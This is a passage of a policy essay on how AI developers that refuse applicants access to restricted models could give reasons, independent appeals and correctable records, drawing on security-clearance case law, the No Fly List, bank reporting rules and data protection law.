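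The European Court of Human Rights then took a more lenient view of security clearances in *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017). Regner was deputy to the first vice-minister of defence. The Czech security authority withdrew his clearance in 2006 because of an intelligence report, but its decision did not state the underlying facts, as Preziosi (2017) points out in a critical commentary. The undisclosed evidence was decisive, according to the court's information note. A majority nevertheless found no violation, largely because independent Czech judges had seen all the documents and could have overturned the decision. The majority added that the authorities should ideally have given him at least a brief account of the accusations.

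The case most similar to an AI access programme is *protectus* (2024), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Protectus was a Slovak company with a clearance for Slovak secrets and a certificate for EU secrets. The Slovak security authority had classified reports, as well as unclassified information that the company or its directors were under criminal investigation and that the company had paid "unusual sums" to other firms under investigation. The authority let protectus comment on the unclassified information, then revoked both the clearance and the certificate.

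The court held that protectus was entitled to the essence of the grounds for losing its EU certificate. A judge's access to the whole file was "necessary, albeit insufficient", and so was a lawyer's access if the lawyer couldn't discuss the file with the client. If the authority withholds material without good reason, the judge must decide the case without it. The court left the Slovak judges to decide whether protectus had already learned enough.

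Under the ruling, EU law did not cover the revocation of the Slovak clearance. But protectus had lost the certificate only because it had lost the clearance, so it had to be told the grounds for losing the clearance as well.

### Why the courts disagree

| Case | What the person stood to lose | Did the court require a gist? |
|---|---|---|
| *Greene* | A job and, in practice, a profession | Not decided; nobody had authorised the procedure |
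| *Egan* | A job at one base | Not at issue; he had seen the evidence |
| *AF* | Freedom of movement | Yes |
| *Tariq* | A discrimination claim over a lost clearance | No |
| *ZZ* | The right to return to Britain | Yes |
| *Regner* | A senior post | No, because judges had seen the evidence |
| *protectus* | A certificate for EU secrets | Yes |

Some of the difference depends on what the person stood to lose. Courts demand more disclosure before the state confines someone than before it takes away a clearance. The U.S. Supreme Court also considered the stakes in 1961, when it ruled against Rachel Brawner, a cook whom the Navy had barred from one of its sites on unexplained security grounds. It did so partly because she could still cook anywhere else, while Greene could no longer work as an aeronautical engineer. An AI developer's refusal would normally be closer to Brawner's case, but it would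 be more like Greene's if nobody could earn a living as a security tester without the restricted models.

Regner lost and protectus won because the two European courts had different rules. The stakes don't explain the difference, since both cases were about clearances. The human rights court considered whether the proceedings were fair as a whole, so a judge's full access to the file could make up for what Regner wasn't told. The EU court required that applicants be told a minimum amount, even if a judge had seen the whole file.

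Even the lenient approach depends on a judge properly examining the case. In *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights found the safeguards inadequate when a Turkish court had relied on documents that the applicants never saw, even in summary, and had not assessed the merits. *Regner* therefore offers developers little reassurance. No independent judge reads the secret file when an applicant is refused entry to an access programme, so a developer that gives no gist provides neither of the protections the European courts relied on.

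### Whether any of this binds a developer

The American Constitution guarantees due process, or fair procedure before the government takes someone's life, liberty or property, but this guarantee restrains the government and not private companies. The European rulings likewise concern what states and their courts must do. An AI developer that reads a rival's tip and refuses an applicant without explanation therefore generally breaks none of these rules. Other laws may still apply, including the contract with an existing customer and European data protection law, which can require companies to explain some automated decisions, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* describes.

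A government's involvement complicates this. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, the US Supreme Court held that a private decision normally counts as the government's only if the government coerced it or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. If an agency passes on a report and leaves the developer to decide, the decision is probably still private. A legal order like the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 is clearly the government's act. The White House's request about SK Telecom is somewhere between the two, and whether it made the decision the government's might depend on what officials said would happen if Anthropic refused.

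Even then, the applicant would probably do best to sue the government. Greene sued the heads of the armed services, not the company that dismissed him. The company had asked the Navy to discuss the matter, and the Navy replied that this "will serve no useful purpose". An applicant would also have to show the loss of something the Constitution protects. That is difficult for someone who has never had access to the model, if its owner promised access to nobody, and somewhat easier for an existing user whose business depends on it. A foreign company with little presence in the United States might have no constitutional claim.

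A developer under a government order can still ask the agency to approve a gist of the reasons, or at least to let the developer tell the applicant that a government made the decision. If the order forbids even that, the developer should say only that it can't give a reason.

### The case for silence

The people most at risk from a gist are the sources. If a gang learns that somebody reported the Keyhook transfer, it may be able to identify the informant just by considering who knew about it, and could kill them. The agency knows this danger much better than the developer does. If it expects every warning to reach the suspect in some form, it may stop sending warnings, and the developer will then approve people it would have refused. The American government similarly argued in *Greene* that informants would stop talking unless it kept their names and statements secret.

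Unlike the courts, access programmes also have to consider that people may apply to find out what the authorities know. AF didn't apply for a control order, but anyone can apply to an AI developer, and Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. A criminal group could submit applications from several front companies and use the replies to learn which of its members the authorities had noticed. An informative gist would make this easy and reliable. The group would learn much less from refusals without reasons.

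Lord Hoffmann added that replies seldom matter when the evidence is strong. In his experience, charges that looked unanswerable rarely turned out to have an answer, though lawyers like to recall the exceptions. He also thought it mattered how many guilty people go free to spare one innocent person, and that a system that freed a thousand might not protect the public. This argument is stronger for the most dangerous capabilities, and a refused firm loses business but not its liberty.

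### The case for a minimum gist

Hoffmann's argument works for strong evidence, but a reviewer at an AI company often can't tell whether the evidence is strong. He was writing about experienced judges who had read the closed file and heard a special advocate challenge it, while the reviewer may have two sentences from an agency. As a judge quoted by the House of Lords in *AF* explained, even a special advocate can't supply an innocent explanation that only the accused knows. The agency can't supply it either, or it presumably wouldn't have made the report. In Marsh's case, the explanation is the licence to the Riga company, and that licence is in Marsh's files.

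Agencies also tend to overstate how much they must hide. Lady Hale observed in an earlier control order case that officials elsewhere, when pressed, had found they could disclose more than they first thought. In the *protectus* case, too, the security authority refused to show the company's lawyer any classified documents, but when a judge asked it to reconsider, it released two and withheld the rest to protect its sources. No judge will press an agency on behalf of a refused applicant, so the developer has to do it.

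Asking for a gist can also expose an empty allegation. An agency that has to write down what the applicant did, and roughly when, may find that it has no particular conduct in mind. "Ties to China", for example, doesn't describe anything the applicant did. If the agency can describe the conduct to the reviewer but can't disclose it to the applicant, the reviewer at least knows that the allegation concerns specific conduct.

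The danger to sources is a good reason to withhold particular details, and sometimes a whole gist, but it doesn't justify silence about every report. Many reports come from public records, the developer's own logs or people who don't mind being named. The developer can also make probing harder by verifying identities before it sends any gist, so that front companies have to produce real owners. It can also limit how often related applicants may reapply.

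A sensible policy would therefore make a gist the default and require a written reason for each exception, such as that it would identify an informant or alert someone under investigation. Borrowing from Eisenhower's order, the developer could let only a senior executive refuse someone without a gist. The executive would have to read the file first and give the report less weight because the applicant had no chance to answer it. The executive should also set a date to ask the agency again. If the informant has left the gang by then, the developer could ask Marsh about Keyhook.

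## Giving refused applicants an independent review

Suppose Daniel Marsh, the co-owner of the testing firm, finds the licence showing that he supplied the Keyhook program to a company in Riga. He sends it in, and the reviewer refuses the firm anyway because the agency won't change its mind. Under Anthropic's current rules the firm could reapply but not appeal, and the same report would still be in its file.

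An appeal is worth having only if the person who hears it took no part in the first decision and can:

- read the whole file, including undisclosed reports, because the mistake may be there;
- question the originator, for example about whether anyone saw Marsh hand over the software;
- hear from the applicant, who needs at least a gist to say anything useful;
- change the decision, or send it back with instructions.

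Most existing systems lack at least one of these.

### The No Fly List

The US No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. An FBI-run screening centre lists people it reasonably suspects might commit certain acts of terrorism. As lawyers for some listed people have argued, the centre could under this standard list a person it thinks is probably harmless.

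Until 2015, a traveller whom an airline turned away could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. If the traveller's name matched one on the terrorist watchlist, the department passed the complaint to the screening centre, which consulted the agency that had put the name forward. The traveller then got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. If the traveller went to court, the judge received the government's file, but the traveller saw only the papers they had submitted.

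Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged this process in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a case in the US District Court for the District of Oregon. One of them, Marine Corps veteran Ayman Latif, could not board a flight home from Cairo in April 2010. He missed the medical evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. The government let him fly home that August on a "one-time waiver".

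Judge Anna Brown ruled that the process violated the travellers' right to due process. The people reviewing the complaints could see the secret evidence and remove a name from the list, but the travellers did not know which allegations to answer. Going to court did little to help, she wrote, because the judge would read the same one-sided file and ask only whether the suspicion was reasonable. She left the government to design a new process, and suggested giving travellers unclassified summaries of the evidence or letting lawyers with security clearances see it.

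Her opinion also describes the case of KindHearts, a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. KindHearts sent 1,369 pages of evidence with its reply, and the Treasury lost the submission. An office should at least confirm what it has received, because a right to reply is of little use if nobody reads the reply.

Under the process the government introduced in 2015, a US citizen or permanent resident who complains after an airline turns them away can learn whether they are on the list. If they ask for more, a second letter names the criterion they supposedly meet and may summarise the evidence. They can reply in writing. The screening centre then makes a recommendation, but the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes the final decision or sends the case back for more information. Travellers who face only extra screening learn less, because the department generally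 doesn't tell them why it selected them, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*.

While revising the process, the government told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list after all. Four who were still on it continued the case. The government had given three of them fairly detailed allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia, but had given the fourth only one sentence, about its concerns over "the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. All four disputed the allegations but none sent evidence, which is hardly surprising in the fourth case because he could only guess what would help.

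Judge Raymond Fisher, writing for a federal appeals court in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), upheld the new process for these four. He held that listed people are normally entitled to all the reasons for their listing and the original evidence. The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified, disclosure would truly affect national security, and no summary or lawyer with security clearance could safely fill the gap. Courts should ask what the government withheld and why less drastic measures would not work. But the four had no right to a live hearing with cross-examination of witnesses, and the court accepted the low standard of suspicion. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented them, objects on its page *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that the government still withholds its full reasons and any evidence it has that favours the listed person.

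GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) gives the latest outcomes. From December 2021 to September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent in about 20,000 complaints, of which only 289 concerned the watchlist. (TSA now expects about 26,000 applicants a year, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Needs Permission to Help People They Wrongly Flagged*.)

| Result of the 289 complaints about the watchlist | People | Share |
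|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but confused with someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 | 3% |

So complaining changed something for about four in ten complainants. The 88 removals show that the government was restricting dozens of people whom it saw no need to restrict once it reviewed their cases. Some of those listings may have been justified at first, because people's circumstances change.

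Far fewer people used the new procedure for the No Fly List. Nine asked for the reasons. By the end of the period, officials had removed one from the list, and the other eight were still waiting. TSA acknowledges that the law requires a "timely and fair process", but GAO had to recommend that officials set overall time limits for these cases. But when a person who has complained also sues, the screening centre gives agencies ten days to send any new information.

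A person can also get off the no-fly list without learning why they were on it. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who had emigrated from Sudan, says that FBI agents told him during a trip there that he was on the list and offered to help him get off it if he became an informant. He sued. The government later removed him, promised not to put him back on the basis of "currently available information", and asked the courts to dismiss the case. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that it can't reasonably be expected to recur, and that the government's promise didn't show this. The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue without deciding whether the original listing was lawful.

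A developer could make Marsh the same kind of promise by quietly restoring his firm's access but leaving the report in the file. The next reviewer might then refuse the firm again. Whoever upholds an appeal should therefore record what was wrong with the first decision and whether anyone may still rely on the report.

### Clearance hearings and appeals

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals offers contractors' staff a hearing before a judge, which the No Fly List process does not. Jones explains in *DOHA Hearings* that the government sends a statement of reasons, and the person has 20 days to answer each allegation under oath and ask for a hearing. The judge, a Defense Department lawyer, usually holds the hearing by video. Both sides can cross-examine witnesses, but the judge can't compel anyone to appear. One software engineer waited 266 days between her statement of reasons and the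 judge's refusal, 43 of them because of a government shutdown.

Replying makes a large difference. ClearanceJobs gives rounded figures for a typical year some time ago, in which 2,200 people received a statement of reasons. About 500 didn't reply and lost. Of the 1,700 who replied, 400 won on their written answer alone. Judges cleared another 450 and refused 850, so half of those who replied got or kept a clearance. Some of the 500 may have stayed silent because they had no good answer, so the chance to reply may not explain all of the difference.

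The losing side can appeal to a three-judge Appeal Board, which accepts no new evidence and looks only for errors in the first judge's decision. ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* (2021) reports a study by lawyer Sheldon Cohen of all 898 board decisions from January 2000 to May 2006.

| Who appealed | Appeals | Decision reversed | Sent back to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
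| Applicants | 745 | 6 (0.8%) | 23 (3%) |
| The government | 153 | 82 (54%) | 42 (27%) |

When the board sent decisions back, most judges reached the same result with better reasoning. Later evidence is less complete. In the first 24 appeals of 2018, the board upheld 22 refusals, reversed one and sent one back, according to ClearanceJobs' *What Are Your Chances of Winning a Security Clearance Appeal* (2018). The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals lists 110 Appeal Board decisions for 2025 but does not total the outcomes.

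An access programme has little reason to copy the Appeal Board. If a wrongful refusal is based on a false report, the applicant needs to bring new evidence, and the board would not accept it. One thorough review that allows new evidence is likely to correct more mistakes than two levels of appeal.

The American system has also had trouble keeping reviewers separate from investigators. DCSA, which carries out most background investigations, had begun holding hearings for service members and civilian staff of the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). In February 2026 the Pentagon's chief lawyer stopped them in the department's *Legal Determination* (2026), ruling that the investigating agency could not hold such hearings and that decisions based on them were void. He also found that DCSA had failed to meet requirements on lawyers, witnesses and timely disclosure of evidence.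 In May a Justice Department opinion agreed that the roles conflicted, reasoning that someone outside the investigation could take "a fresh view of the evidence", according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026). At an AI developer, this would mean that the team that investigates applicants should not hear their appeals.

Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel is independent of the departments whose decisions it reviews, but it can only advise. It hears appeals from civil servants and contractors' staff who have been refused a clearance or had one withdrawn, and whose internal appeal has failed. It recommends a decision to the head of the department and can also criticise how the department handled the case. People refused a clearance while applying for a job can't use it. An access programme with the same rule would deny independent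 review to most of the people it refuses, since they are new applicants.

### What special advocates can and can't do

Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, at first in immigration cases involving national security. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a security-cleared barrister as the advocate, who can talk freely with the affected person until the government hands over the secret material. After that, the person can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs the court's permission to reply about the case, and the government can oppose the request. In closed hearings, the advocate argues for more disclosure and challenges the evidence that remains secret, sometimes by cross-examining officials.

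In December 2011 most of Britain's special advocates signed a response to the government's Justice and Security Green Paper, which proposed closed hearings in more civil cases. They called such hearings inherently unfair. Besides the ban on talking to the person, they complained that they had no practical way to call evidence of their own and could not effectively challenge refusals to disclose. They said the government often delivered material late and blacked out parts of documents even in the advocates' copies. They also said courts accepted second- and third-hand hearsay, frequently without anyone identifying its original source.

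A special advocate for Marsh could usefully question the agency about how its informant knew of the Keyhook transfer, but could not ask Marsh who else had received the program.

Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee, which heard complaints about refused clearances until 2019, had a better arrangement. Its lawyers could keep questioning the complainant after reading the secret file, as long as their questions did not reveal its contents. Such a lawyer could have asked Marsh for a list of everyone who received any of his firm's software in 2025. This takes skill, because a careless question can reveal as much as a gist, but it costs less than hiring a separate advocate.

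### Why the success rate of appeals doesn't measure accuracy

In Cohen's figures, the clearance judges' refusals were almost never overturned when appealed, but their approvals were overturned more than half the time. This difference is more likely to come from how the two sides chose which decisions to appeal than from the judges being more accurate when they refused people. The government's lawyers handle many cases and can choose to appeal only the decisions they think are weakest. An applicant has one case and a strong reason to fight it, however poor the chances. The rule that doubts count against the applicant probably helped the government too.

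The same problem would affect an access programme. Suppose a developer refuses 400 applicants in a year, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 of the 400 appeal. If half of the wrongly refused appeal and the review catches every mistake, 20 appeals succeed. If only 4 of the 40 appeal, because the rest can't tell what they are supposed to have done, 4 succeed. The success rate drops from 20% to 4%, although the developer made 40 mistakes in both cases. A falling success rate could therefore mean that decisions have improved or that notices have become vaguer. At least 21 of 51 appeals succeeded in the select agent programme's early years, but that doesn't show how many of its other refusals were wrong.

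A developer can better estimate how many refusals were mistaken by re-examining a random sample of those that nobody appealed. Suppose that 100 of 400 refused applicants appeal and 20 succeed. If a check of 60 of the other 300 refusals finds 4 mistakes, there are probably about 20 mistakes among the 300. The total would then be about 40, or 10% of refusals, though the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Whoever checks the sample should contact the originators again and invite the applicants to comment, because rereading a file will not show that a report in it is false. The developer should also sample approvals, because appeals will not reveal those that were mistaken.

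### A review that a developer could afford

The following procedure would give most refused applicants a real chance of correcting a mistake:

1. The applicant has 30 days to appeal, at no charge, and can send new evidence. The developer confirms what it has received.
2. An *appeal officer*, who has not worked on the case, reads the whole file and speaks to the applicant if that would help.
3. If an undisclosed report counted against the applicant, a reviewer from outside the company also examines the case. The originator has ten working days to answer that reviewer's questions.
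4. The developer sends its decision 20 working days after the appeal, with as much of the reasoning as it can safely disclose.

Independent review takes a modest amount of staff time. If a developer refuses 400 applicants a year, a quarter of them appeal and each appeal takes four hours, the appeals take 400 hours, or about ten weeks' work for one person. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which adds the other checks.

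| Work | Cases | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Extra outside review where there is an undisclosed report | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Random sample of other refusals | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Random sample of approvals | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Total | | | 880 |

This is about half of one employee's working year. Four hours may be too few for a complicated company, but if every appeal took twice as long, the total would still be less than one full-time job.

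The outside reviewer could be a retired judge or a security-cleared lawyer. Several developers could share the cost and appoint the reviewer for a fixed term, so that no single company could dismiss them after an unwelcome decision. Getting access to the evidence would be harder. If the agency has given the developer only two sentences, the reviewer will see no more than that unless the agency agrees to share more. The agency might trust a cleared former judge with a report it would never show to a company, and the judge could then tell the developer only whether the evidence supports the allegation.

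An agency may also ignore the questions. The outside reviewer should then decide without the answers and give the report less weight, but should not treat silence as proof that the applicant is harmless. For a dangerous tier, the reviewer might uphold the refusal for 60 days and ask again.

The outside reviewer's decision should normally be binding, or the developer will be tempted to follow it only when convenient. But the developer is responsible for what its model helps people do, and it may have good reason to think the reviewer is wrong, so it could let its chief executive override a decision in writing and publish how often this happens. If a government has legally ordered the refusal, the reviewer can't reverse it, but may be able to tell the applicant which government to complain to.

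Limited access during the appeal would reduce the harm that delay causes existing customers. Marsh's firm, for example, could keep a product that finds flaws and suggests fixes, and lose only the ability to write exploits. Latif's waiver is a rough precedent, since the government let him make one flight while keeping him off others. The case for interim access is weaker for new applicants, who have no work to interrupt. Interim access would be unwise for anyone accused of passing their access to others, unless the limited product would also be harmless if shared.

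### Hostile applicants who appeal to learn what the office knows

US officials generally refuse to say who is on the watchlist because, as GAO reports, people who found out could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. A criminal group that is refused access might likewise appeal to find out how much the developer knows. But it will already have learned most of what it can from the refusal and any gist it was given. The review need not disclose more, because the outside reviewer can question the agency without passing on the answers.

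However, if appeals took a week in ordinary cases and a month in cases with undisclosed reports, applicants could tell from the delay that there was a report. The procedure above therefore sends every decision after 20 working days. This means simple mistakes take longer to correct, although an applicant who is only missing a certificate can reapply instead.

Successful appeals are more useful to a hostile group than failed ones. It could try different stories through several front companies and see which story worked. The developer should allow one appeal for each refusal, link appeals from firms that share owners or documents, and avoid saying which piece of evidence led it to reverse the refusal. Appealing is also risky for liars, because they have to supply contracts, names and dates that somebody may check.

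The No Fly List is mildly reassuring about the risk of probing. Since 2015 the government has confirmed to some Americans that they are on the list, and only nine asked for the reasons in the 22 months that GAO examined. But they could ask only after an airline had turned them away, while anyone can apply to an AI developer online. If probing became a problem, the developer could shorten the gists it gives applicants and keep the review. Even if the applicant learns nothing, an outside reviewer can still find some mistakes by reading the file and questioning the originator.

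## Storing, sharing and correcting adverse records

Even if Marsh's firm wins its appeal, the developer will still have the agency's report on file, and so will any company the developer warned. Those companies could keep refusing the firm for years without hearing about the appeal. The AI developers borrowed their know-your-customer checks from banks, which have struggled with this problem for decades.

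### Suspicious activity reports

An American bank must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days. The bank doesn't have to prove its suspicion. Federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, since a money launderer could then move the money or destroy evidence. The law also protects the bank if the customer sues over the report.

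A bank therefore risks little by filing a weak report and a great deal by failing to file a serious one. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2023 fiscal year. Regulators have proposed focusing on "significant or systemic" failures, which might reduce the pressure to report everything.

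Evidence on how many suspicious activity reports (SARs) prove useful is patchy. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members, which reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 SARs in 2017. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates their use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. When GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, it estimated that 72% had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

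Reports can also be useful in bulk. FinCEN recently used 33,904 of them to identify about $12.7 billion in activity linked to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. But none of these figures measures how often a report is right about the customer it names. Banks seldom learn what became of their reports, so they can't work out a likelihood ratio for them. AI developers that pass warnings to agencies will have the same problem unless they ask for the results.

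Banks can also warn each other. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act of 2001 protects them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Sharing is voluntary, and both banks must have registered with FinCEN. The recipient must keep the information secure and may use it only for certain purposes, such as deciding whether to open or keep an account. Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* explains that a bank can't share a SAR or reveal that one exists, but can discuss the facts behind it with other banks.

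The government wants more of this sharing. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that in June 2026 FinCEN spelled out what banks may share to stop scams, and the Bank Policy Institute asked Congress to put the protection into law. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud* that the next month two banking regulators encouraged banks to follow FinCEN's guidance. Section 314(b) itself gives customers no right to see or correct what one bank tells another.

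### The Finsbury Park Mosque

Banks also buy information about risky customers. One of the main sources is World-Check, a database that in 2017 reportedly covered 2.7 million people and organisations and had more than 10,000 subscribers. World-Check also lists politicians, officials and their families, so an entry doesn't always mean that somebody suspects wrongdoing. A 2014 version included Maud Windsor, the nine-month-old daughter of a minor British royal, according to *World-Check*, an article by Patrick (2017) for the law firm Farrer & Co.

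Finsbury Park Mosque in London was listed under "terrorism". It had once been notorious for extremist preaching, but its managers had run it lawfully since 2005. HSBC withdrew its banking services in 2014 because of the listing, according to Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing*. Several other banks then refused to take the mosque as a customer. The mosque learned the reason only in 2015, from the BBC, according to iMediaEthics' *Thomson Reuters Pays £10K after Linking Mosque to Terrorism*.

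The mosque sued for libel. In February 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised in court and agreed to pay £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017). The mosque's lawyers told IBTimes UK (2017) that 25 to 30 others who believed they were on the database had also contacted them. Those claims were untested. People without help from a lawyer or journalist may never discover that they have an entry.

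World-Check told its subscribers not to end a business relationship solely because of a listing. But Patrick points out that its terms also required subscribers to keep listings secret, and that its reports threatened legal action against any subscriber who told the person or organisation listed. HSBC could hardly have checked the allegation properly without asking the mosque. An AI developer that buys such a database should insist on the right to give applicants a gist of any listing against them.

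Patrick also advises people to correct their entries in the databases of World-Check's competitors, which probably draw on the same sources. The victim of one false record may therefore have to find several companies and persuade each to correct it, since none is responsible for telling the others.

### Reasons for closing an account

Britain now requires payment companies, including banks, to give customers 90 days' notice, up from two months, before closing an account under an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). It must also tell customers that they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes between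 customers and financial firms.

Vixio notes that the notice period has exceptions, and the law firm TLT says companies can agree with corporate customers that the rules won't apply. British law still forbids a bank to tip off a customer about a report of suspected money laundering, so the customers a bank suspects of the most serious conduct are the least likely to get a useful explanation.

American banks have no general duty to explain why they close a customer's account. In June, Berry (2026) reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had recently lost accounts abruptly. Experts attributed the closures to the government's immigration policies, but without reasons from the banks, customers could only guess.

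Banks sometimes cite the secrecy of SARs to justify saying nothing. But in September 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators restated that existing law lets a bank discuss the transactions and documents behind a report as long as it doesn't reveal the report. According to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), the bank can tell a customer that a closure may relate to suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make explanations compulsory.

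A developer could use the same distinction. If it asked everyone who wanted advanced access to list the recipients of any attack software they had supplied in the past two years, it could ask Marsh about the Riga company without revealing that a report existed.

### What AI developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members include the largest American AI developers. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

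- flaws in AI models, including ways round their safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks.

The agreement can cover people as well as software, because its examples of threats include "potential threat actors". Six companies were taking part by May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes "threat actor profiling" and detecting misuse in its list of permitted uses, but the list does not mention deciding who gets access to a model. The list is therefore less explicit than section 314(b), which names decisions about accounts. A member might still argue that turning away a known attacker is part of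 detecting misuse.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, most of the shared information is technical, but "in limited circumstances" it may include personal data, such as online identifiers, users' prompts, the model's output and the times of suspected misuse. People can ask the forum to show them, correct or delete their data, but it may refuse, for example if disclosure would harm someone else's privacy. The forum sets no fixed period for keeping the data.

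Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor its members appear to have said publicly that they exchange the names of refused applicants or banned users. The forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, gives mainly technical examples of what members had shared, such as collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. It also announces plans to try sharing information with other AI companies.

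AI companies probably do share some information about banned users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company had disrupted malicious operations and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Its overview doesn't specify whether the partners received names. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the forum to detect customers who train rival models on their models' output. That would be hard to do without exchanging some details about accounts.

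Competitors who agree to turn away the same customer also risk being accused of an illegal boycott. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Such a law would make it easier to share warnings, so it would be a good place to require corrections too.

### Rights under European data protection law

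The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. If Marsh lived in the EU and a developer offered him its service there, he would have rights over the report that names him, but his company would have no such rights of its own.

A company that gets personal data about someone from another source must normally tell that person within a month, even if they haven't asked. If they do ask, the company must also provide a copy of the data, any available information about its source, and the identity of any known recipients. But a company may withhold information that would harm other people's rights, such as an informant's name, and governments can restrict access to protect national security or criminal investigations. Those restrictions would probably cover parts of the Keyhook report, but they wouldn't justify hiding every record in the file.

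The right of access can reveal a lot about why a decision was made. In 2023 the British politician Nigel Farage used Britain's version of it to get a dossier of about 40 pages on why the private bank Coutts was closing his account. Parallel Parliament's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) records that Baroness Neville-Rolfe cited the closure when the House of Lords debated the new notice rules.

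The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person normally has a right to human intervention.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny refusing anyone, leaving the applicant with a lender that could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

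*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula would not. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

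These rulings would matter most to people whom a developer's software refused or banned. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, they might also apply to a verification company if a developer followed its automated risk score almost every time. They would help an applicant less if a reviewer had properly considered an agency's written report, because a person would then have made the decision. It is also uncertain whether losing access to an AI model is a significant enough effect for the rulings to apply, though it probably would be for a freelance tester who depended on the model.

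### Credit-reporting law in the United States

American law protects people best when an outside firm compiles the report on them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns someone down because of such a report must tell them, name the firm and explain their right to a free copy. The person can dispute errors, and the firm normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete what it can't verify. The firm must leave out most adverse information after seven years, although criminal convictions can stay indefinitely.

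The Act applies to firms that regularly assemble information on individuals so that others can decide whether to give them credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. It covers non-profit cooperatives as well as businesses, so it might cover a blacklist that AI developers ran together. Whether it covers decisions about access to an AI model is unsettled. It does not cover reports about companies or a developer's account of its own dealings with a customer.

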